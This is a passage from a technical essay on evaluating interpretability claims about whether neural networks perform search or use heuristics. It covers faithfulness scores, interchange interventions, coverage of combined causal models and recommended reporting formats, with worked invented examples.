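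4. Look for a pattern in the worst cases and write it down as a rule. Then generate new graphs that fit the rule and others that don't but are otherwise similar, and check whether the disagreement follows the rule.

Researchers have already used parts of this procedure. Ye and colleagues used separate chains to make a named heuristic fail, Saparov and colleagues used balanced graphs to block several shortcuts, and Jenner and colleagues kept puzzles that a weak network failed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sorted the results and looked for patterns, but they studied language tasks and did not yet use adversarial scores to find better circuits, which they leave for future work. Optimising pairs of graphs until a network's answer differs from that of search, as in the third step, is a proposal.

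The third step can find failures unrelated to the heuristic from the first step. In the example at the start of this section, reordering the edges in the input would eventually place the edge that leads to the goal last, and the disagreement would rise sharply. The fourth step is needed because the optimisation selects extreme cases, which may share features by chance.

The easiest place to start is with the inputs the network gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends sorting prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, then checking how often the circuit gives the same wrong answer on the model's errors. By this standard, a circuit that gets the right answer where the model is wrong has failed to explain the model. The same is true of a high-level model that only searches. If the network's errors keep matching the neighbour that a certain heuristic would choose,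 that heuristic should be the next one to test.

One reproducible failure refutes the claim that a network searches on every input, but estimating how common such failures are would require a separate random sample. Optimisation tends to produce strange graphs, and a failure on a graph unlike anything in training would not show that the network uses a heuristic on ordinary ones. Allowing only changes that produce graphs the training method could have generated reduces this problem. If the optimisation finds no failures, it may have been too weak to find them, as Bushnaq and colleagues' figures for 20 and 160 steps illustrate.

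### Failures caused by a small denominator

An extreme score doesn't always mean that an explanation has failed badly. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied this in the faithfulness ratio, f, calculated for one input at a time. They define unfaithfulness as |1 − f|. With the earlier formula for f, this is

|m(circuit) − m(full network)| / |m(full network) − m(empty)|.

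Unfaithfulness is the gap between the circuit and the network, divided by how much the network's preference changes between the original input and its counterfactual. With a gap of 0.05, unfaithfulness is 0.1 if the preference changes by 0.5, but 20 if it changes by only 0.0025.

Wu and colleagues observed values like these on a task where GPT-2 small must choose between singular and plural verbs. One sentence had an unfaithfulness of 20, while most others built on the same template had low values. The researchers had found a separate circuit for each sentence, so averaging over inputs didn't cause the difference. The score was also erratic for the same sentence, rising from 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections to around 80 with a larger one.

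The highest scores tended to occur on inputs where the denominator was small, and the gap in the numerator also tended to be smaller on those inputs than elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found the same trends on three tasks in two models and concluded that most of this variation is benign.

The gap doesn't shrink in proportion to the denominator. When an input produces a weaker preference, the most important connections contribute much less, but the minor ones contribute only slightly less. A circuit that keeps the important connections therefore leaves out a larger share of the total.

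Researchers can check for this problem by reporting the gap and the denominator separately. If the gap is ordinary and the denominator is tiny, the high score is not evidence of an unusual failure. But a tiny denominator may still be worth investigating in a test of search, because it means the network barely responds to the difference between the two inputs. If search predicts different answers for them, this weak response counts against the claim that the network searches.

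KL divergence has no such denominator, so this objection doesn't explain away the results on romantic objects. But Wu and colleagues found that KL divergence can become infinite when a computer rounds a very small probability to zero. Calculating directly with log probabilities avoids most of these errors. Researchers should also check whether the top answer changes, since a large KL divergence can reflect differences among answers that are all unlikely under the circuit.

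IIA has neither weakness, but it counts a change in the top answer as a complete failure even when two outputs are so nearly tied that a trivial disturbance can reverse them. Reporting the difference in their probabilities would reveal such cases.

### Failures caused by the intervention

A swap combines activations from two runs, which may produce a state the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both natural activations, gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found that three common methods, including DAS, move activations away from their natural distribution in real models.

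This can be harmless, for example if the later layers ignore the difference. It is a problem if the swap activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. They build a small network in which one unit is inactive on every natural input. An intervention meant to change the network's answer from B to A activates that unit, and in one of the two cases this alone produces the answer A. The explanation then appears to pass the test, although the network never uses this pathway on natural inputs.

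The same disturbance can also cause a failure only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues add a further input, the altered network still outputs A if that input is low, but outputs C once it exceeds 0.75. Without the intervention, no value below 1 would produce C. Optimising for disagreement is especially likely to find such failures because it favours unusual combinations.

Resample ablation raises the same concern, since it mixes activations from two prompts. The recipient circuit's mean KL fell from 5.15 to 0.59 when the prompts matched, so much of the disagreement in the harder test depended on the choice of patch prompt. This doesn't show that either the failures that disappeared or those that remained were artefacts.

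Grant and colleagues' work suggests several checks:

- Measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones, and compare this with the usual distances among natural activations.
- Move the altered activation to a nearby point in the region that natural activations occupy, then run the remaining layers again. If the failure disappears, it may have been an artefact.
- List any units that become active after the swap but are inactive on natural inputs with the same variable values.
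- Repeat the intervention in different contexts.

None of these checks is decisive. For example, moving an activation back towards natural ones may also remove the information the swap was supposed to transfer. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to identify harmful cases.

They also try to prevent the problem by changing how DAS learns its alignment. They average the activations of natural inputs that already have the variable values expected after the swap, and reward alignments whose swaps produce activations close to that average. In an experiment on a Llama model, a small reward of this kind reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

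Even without retraining, comparing a swap with a natural input that should have the same variable values can help show whether a failure is an artefact. Suppose the base is a crossed maze in which C opens onto the exit, and a swap sets M to D. The crossed maze in which D opens onto the exit should put the network in an equivalent state. If the network answers A on that maze but not after the swap, the failure lies in the swap or the alignment, and the network may still be searching. This happens with the conjunction network, which is right on every natural input but fails after some swaps. If the network also gives the wrong answer on the natural maze, the failure can't be an artefact, because it occurs without any intervention.

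## How should fidelity be reported when a network uses several mechanisms?

A network that fails some tests of search may still search on most of its inputs, so if the claim that it always searches is refuted, a narrower claim should replace it. Pîslar and colleagues asked whether an alignment that passes 70% of interchange interventions is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose using different high-level models for different inputs. The result then includes both how many inputs the explanation covers and how accurate it is on them.

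### The largest subset without a failure

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which a high-level model makes no mistakes. They made a graph of 1,000 examples and joined two examples if swaps between them succeeded in both directions. On a clique, a set in which every two examples are joined, the abstraction is exact for the variable being tested. The BERT model had a sizeable clique for almost every variable they tried. A weaker network, which got only 46% of test examples right, had much smaller ones.

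A clique shows where an explanation holds, which an average does not, but a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same clique. Suppose that each of 1,000 inputs fails with exactly one partner and succeeds with the other 998. Only 500 of the 499,500 pairs (0.1%) fail, but a clique can include only one input from each failing pair, so the largest clique contains half of the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues consider the criterion too rigid for this reason.

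### Combining high-level models

Their alternative is a combined causal model. It divides the possible inputs into groups Δ₁, …, Δₖ and assigns a high-level model to each group. If V is a variable of model j, then

V = the value that model j computes, if the input is in Δⱼ; no value, otherwise.

The output rule changes with the group in the same way. In one of their illustrations, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. It adds x and y first if x is at most 3, adds y and z first if x is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if x is larger. The intermediate value is therefore 7 for 2 + 5 + 4 and 9 for 5 + 5 + 4.

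One of the models is trivial. Its only variable is the final answer, so it makes no claim about how the network gets there, and it is correct whenever the network is. Inputs that no other model explains go to the trivial model. Coverage, which Pîslar and colleagues call strength, is the share of inputs that don't:

coverage = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a perfect IIA and a coverage of zero. Assigning every input to one substantive model gives a coverage of 100%, but the IIA may be poor. To balance the two, researchers choose a minimum IIA and try to cover as many inputs as they can without falling below it.

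A report about search has to break coverage down by mechanism, because total coverage doesn't measure the share of inputs on which a network searches. Suppose a network searches crossed mazes and applies the row heuristic to straight ones. A combined model of search and the heuristic has a coverage of 100%, whatever the mix of mazes.

### Assigning four inputs

Pîslar and colleagues divide the inputs by drawing an evaluation graph for each substantive model. Each pair of inputs gets a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. The IIA for a set of inputs is the average weight of the pairs within it, leaving out swaps of an input with itself.

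Here are invented weights for four inputs and two candidate models:

| Pair | Search | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 |
| a and c | 0.5 | 0 |
| a and d | 0.5 | 0 |
| b and c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b and d | 0 | 0 |
| c and d | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Suppose the minimum IIA is 1. The greedy procedure then works as follows:

1. For each model, add up the weights at each input and sort the inputs from highest to lowest. For search the order is a, b, c, d, with totals of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. For the heuristic it is c, d, b, a.
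2. Add inputs in that order as long as the average weight stays at or above the minimum. Search gets a and b, because adding c would lower its average to 0.67. The heuristic gets c and d.
3. Give the largest set to its model and remove those inputs. The two sets are tied here, so say that search takes a and b.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs. The heuristic takes c and d.

Each model alone covers 50% of the inputs with perfect IIA, and together they cover all of them. Their average IIAs over all pairs, 0.42 and 0.25, would have made both look like failures.

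The procedure may not find the best division. With a minimum of 0.6, it would assign inputs a, b and c to search, leaving d with no other input to swap with. It would then assign d to the trivial model, and coverage would fall to 75% even though the minimum is lower.

### Results on addition and logic

Pîslar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the complete sum. In the layers between, the network seemed to be at different stages on different inputs. The most accurate substantive models for these layers had x + y or z alone as their variable, probably because attention only covers earlier tokens, so the network has no access to z while it processes y. At layer 7, combined models covered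 more inputs than their components did when the minimum IIA was between 0.9 and 1, but this advantage disappeared at 0.8.

The second task was to evaluate the 64 logical expressions that have two truth values, an "and" or "or" between them, and up to three negations. A network could work from the inside out, or first move the outer negation inwards, since "not (A or B)" is the same as "(not A) and (not B)". At layer 10, no single model in the reported comparisons covered more than half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, but one combination of models covered 75% and another covered 88%. At an IIA of 80%, every model and combination covered all 64 inputs.

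That convergence is a reason to distrust a threshold of 0.8 on this task. The models include variables from both algorithms, and they can't all describe what the network does on every input. With only two possible outputs, a wrong model often agrees with the network by chance. In the conjunction example, for instance, a network that always outputs False scored 75%.

The 75% and 88% figures are also less impressive than they look. One of the two models behind the 88% has a single variable, which records whether a negation precedes the first truth value, and this is already part of the input. An expression assigned to that model counts fully towards coverage, even though the assignment means only that the network still stores the negation at layer 10.

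The IIA of 100% applies only to swaps within a group. Swaps between groups are excluded because the source has no value for the base's variable. In the combination that covers 75% of the inputs (48 of 64), neither model covers more than 32 on its own. If each model has one group, swaps within the groups make up 27% to 31% of all ordered pairs of different inputs.

### Does the division hold for new inputs?

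The greedy procedure selects inputs because their swaps succeeded and then calculates the success rate on those same swaps, so even a meaningless explanation can score well. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 64 inputs passes. On average, about 16 groups of eight inputs will have all 28 pairs pass. A researcher who found one of these groups could report an IIA of 100% on an eighth of the inputs.

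Pîslar and colleagues held out no inputs. They built their graphs from every possible input and trained each alignment for the logic task on 4,096 pairs, which is also the number of ordered pairs of the 64 expressions. Their division of those inputs doesn't include a rule for predicting which mechanism the network will use on a new one.

*Bucketing the Good Apples*, which shares an author with that study, adds such a rule. It looks for sets in which at least 98% of pairs succeed in both directions, so one failure no longer excludes an input. It then trains a classifier to predict which set an unseen input belongs to. In the entity-binding test with ten groups of items, a rule based only on the group's position was used to select new prompts. On those prompts, the positional account had an IIA of 90%, and 81% of pairs passed in both directions, compared with 24% across all prompts. With a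 classifier that used the network's internal features, the IIA was 98% and the share of pairs passing was 97%.

For a claim about search, the position rule is better to follow than the classifier that uses the network's activations, even though the rule scores lower. Anyone can read the prompt and use a rule such as "the network searches when the lookahead is at least 3" to predict what the network will do before it runs. The classifier needs the activations, so it may identify where the explanation works without giving a reason that people can understand or test.

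A division can generalize to new inputs and still be uninformative. The same paper looked for the part of a Llama model that represents the language spoken in a city. The alignment had an IIA of only 14.3%, but the method found one set of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. A classifier then predicted the sets with 90% accuracy. However, swapping the language representation between two cities that share a language shouldn't change the answer, so neurons that don't affect the answer would pass these tests too. The paper concludes that the alignment separates a few large language clusters and doesn't capture language in general.

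The same problem arises if researchers sort mazes into straight and crossed ones. Swapping the layout variable within either group changes nothing, so every explanation of that variable passes. Each group therefore needs interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results, even if some source inputs must come from another group.

Dividing the inputs carefully can lead to a better explanation. In the paper's logic example, swaps failed between inputs that differed in the value of "o1 and o2", so the researchers made that condition a separate variable and repeated the process. They recovered the whole formula, "(o1 and o2) or o3", and found that the network was not using the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

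### Checking the score on known mechanisms

Choosing the explanation with the highest score, as researchers usually do, can mean choosing the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by its KL divergence from the full network on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the network on 100 other prompts. For the greater-than task, they instead measured how often it gave a valid later year on the new prompts. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

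They ran four automatic methods for finding circuits on four language tasks. When activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method. Most of these errors were small. The circuit ranked higher was only 1 to 2 percentage points worse on average, a difference that is hard to measure with 100 prompts. When zeros replaced the outside activations, the score misranked 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the circuit ranked higher was almost 12 points worse on average.

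Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacements, which change the signals that reach the circuit. They selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the full network's signals around both circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then ranked higher. This is good evidence that the replacements contribute, but it doesn't show how often they cause misranking in general, because the researchers chose the cases and tried up to 50 restorations for each. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself.

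The study includes ten artificial networks from a benchmark called InterpBench, whose designers specified the computation in advance. On one of them, replacing activations with zeros made altered circuits score better than the correct circuit in 72% of comparisons, even though those altered circuits gave the network's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, altered circuits scored better in 1% of comparisons. Because researchers know the correct circuit here, they can tell that zero replacement is the wrong test. Published circuits for language models are a less reliable reference. The one for the docstring task reproduced only 34% of the full network's answers, and several automatic methods found circuits that did better on average.

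These results concern circuits, not IIA, and Geng and colleagues point out that a circuit can match a network's answers without recovering its mechanism. A similar check would still be useful for claims of search. Researchers could build path-finding networks that always search, search only on hard graphs, or never search, and give them to analysts who don't know which is which. If the analysts can't tell the networks apart, their method can't be trusted on a network whose mechanism is unknown. The control by Bayat Makou and colleagues, in which a cue selected one of two rules, is similar, but its rules relied on different groups of components. A control for heuristic fallback should make search rare and let search and the heuristic share components.

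### What to report

There is no standard format for such results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists evaluation among the field's open problems. For a claim that a network searches, a report should give at least the following:

- the scope of the claim, including the task, the source of the inputs and the rule that predicts which mechanism the network uses;
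- the IIA for each regime, with the number of interventions and an interval;
- the number of discriminating interventions in each regime and the share that agree with search;
- coverage, divided into search, named heuristics and the trivial model;
- the 99th percentile of a graded measure of disagreement in each regime;
- the IIA that a network using only the rival heuristic would get on the same interventions.

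Several recent papers recommend parts of this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report a claim's uncertainty, scope and assumptions, along with the remaining alternatives. In a small audit, *Position* (2026) found that papers often report a validation score instead of stating the assumptions that a causal claim needs. It concludes that such scores are necessary but not sufficient. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes testing every confirmed claim on inputs outside the original distribution. In response to the objection that some checks will be impossible for some studies, it suggests that researchers in those cases estimate how uncertain their claims are. In a report on search, researchers who can't name a rival heuristic should likewise say so and leave the entry blank.

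Researchers often use early results to decide what to test next, which can make confidence intervals unreliable. An ordinary 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If researchers recalculate it after each of five equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 14%, not 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid however often researchers check them, even when earlier results determine which inputs are tested next.

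Its method builds on a correction for uneven sampling, which multiplies each result by the intervention's probability under the distribution of interest and divides by its probability in the test. If hard inputs are 10% of ordinary cases but 50% of the test, each hard result gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each easy one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Researchers can then study hard inputs closely and still estimate the average for ordinary cases.

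### The report for four invented networks

The four invented networks with averages between 90.5% and 100% show what the format adds. Suppose researchers run 1,000 interventions on easy inputs and 1,000 on hard ones, without reusing any input. At the earlier rates, 50 of the easy interventions and 500 of the hard ones are discriminating. Suppose also that there are two possible first steps and each network gives 99% probability to the one it chooses. The measure of disagreement is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the step that search predicts.

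| | Search everywhere | Search on hard only | Search on easy only | No search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported scope of search | All inputs | Hard inputs | Easy inputs | None |
| IIA for search, easy | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| IIA for search, hard | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Discriminating interventions passed, easy | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Discriminating interventions passed, hard | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
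| Coverage, search | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Coverage, heuristic | 0% | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 99th percentile of disagreement, easy | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 99th percentile of disagreement, hard | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| IIA of a heuristic-only network, easy | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| IIA of a heuristic-only network, hard | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows show that high scores don't necessarily indicate search. The network that searches only on hard inputs has an IIA of 95% on easy ones, the same as a network that never searches would get. Total coverage is 100% in all four columns, so coverage distinguishes them only when it is divided between search and the heuristic.

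The small number of discriminating interventions on easy inputs limits the conclusions the report can support. With 0 of 50 passed, the 95% Wilson interval for the true pass rate runs from 0% to 7%, so the network could still search on a few easy inputs. With 0 of 500 passed, the upper limit is below 1%.

The coverage figures assume that every failure matches the heuristic's prediction, as it does in these invented networks. In a real network, some failures would probably match neither search nor the heuristic. If such failures were common in a regime, those inputs should be assigned to the trivial model until someone finds a better explanation, and total coverage would fall below 100%.

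### When a plain average is enough

A full report takes much more work than a single number, and some questions don't need it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* treats the overall IIA as a preliminary signal. A score near chance means the alignment is probably uninformative, an intermediate score needs investigation, and a near-perfect score may mean the hypothesis is already adequate.

How close to perfect the average must be depends on how rare the discriminating interventions are. In the invented test set, using the heuristic on all easy inputs lowers the average by 4.5 points, and using it on all hard inputs lowers it by 5. An average reliably above 95.5% would rule out both. An average of 99% would still be compatible with using the heuristic on a fifth of the hard interventions, because that lowers the average by only 1 point (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01). Researchers who don't know how common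 hard inputs are can't do this calculation and shouldn't rely on the average.

If researchers have already compared the regimes and found the same high agreement on discriminating interventions in each, pooling the results loses little and gives a narrower interval. An average is also the right measure when the question is about an average. For example, someone who wants to replace a network with a simpler program may need to know how often the two will give different outputs on a known and stable mix of inputs. They can estimate this from ordinary agreement on a random sample of those inputs, whether or not the network searches.

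Averages also help narrow down where to look. A researcher choosing among 12 layers can rank them by IIA on a common set of interventions and examine the best few more closely. That set should include enough hard interventions, because if most are easy, a layer that matters only when the network searches may rank too low to be examined.
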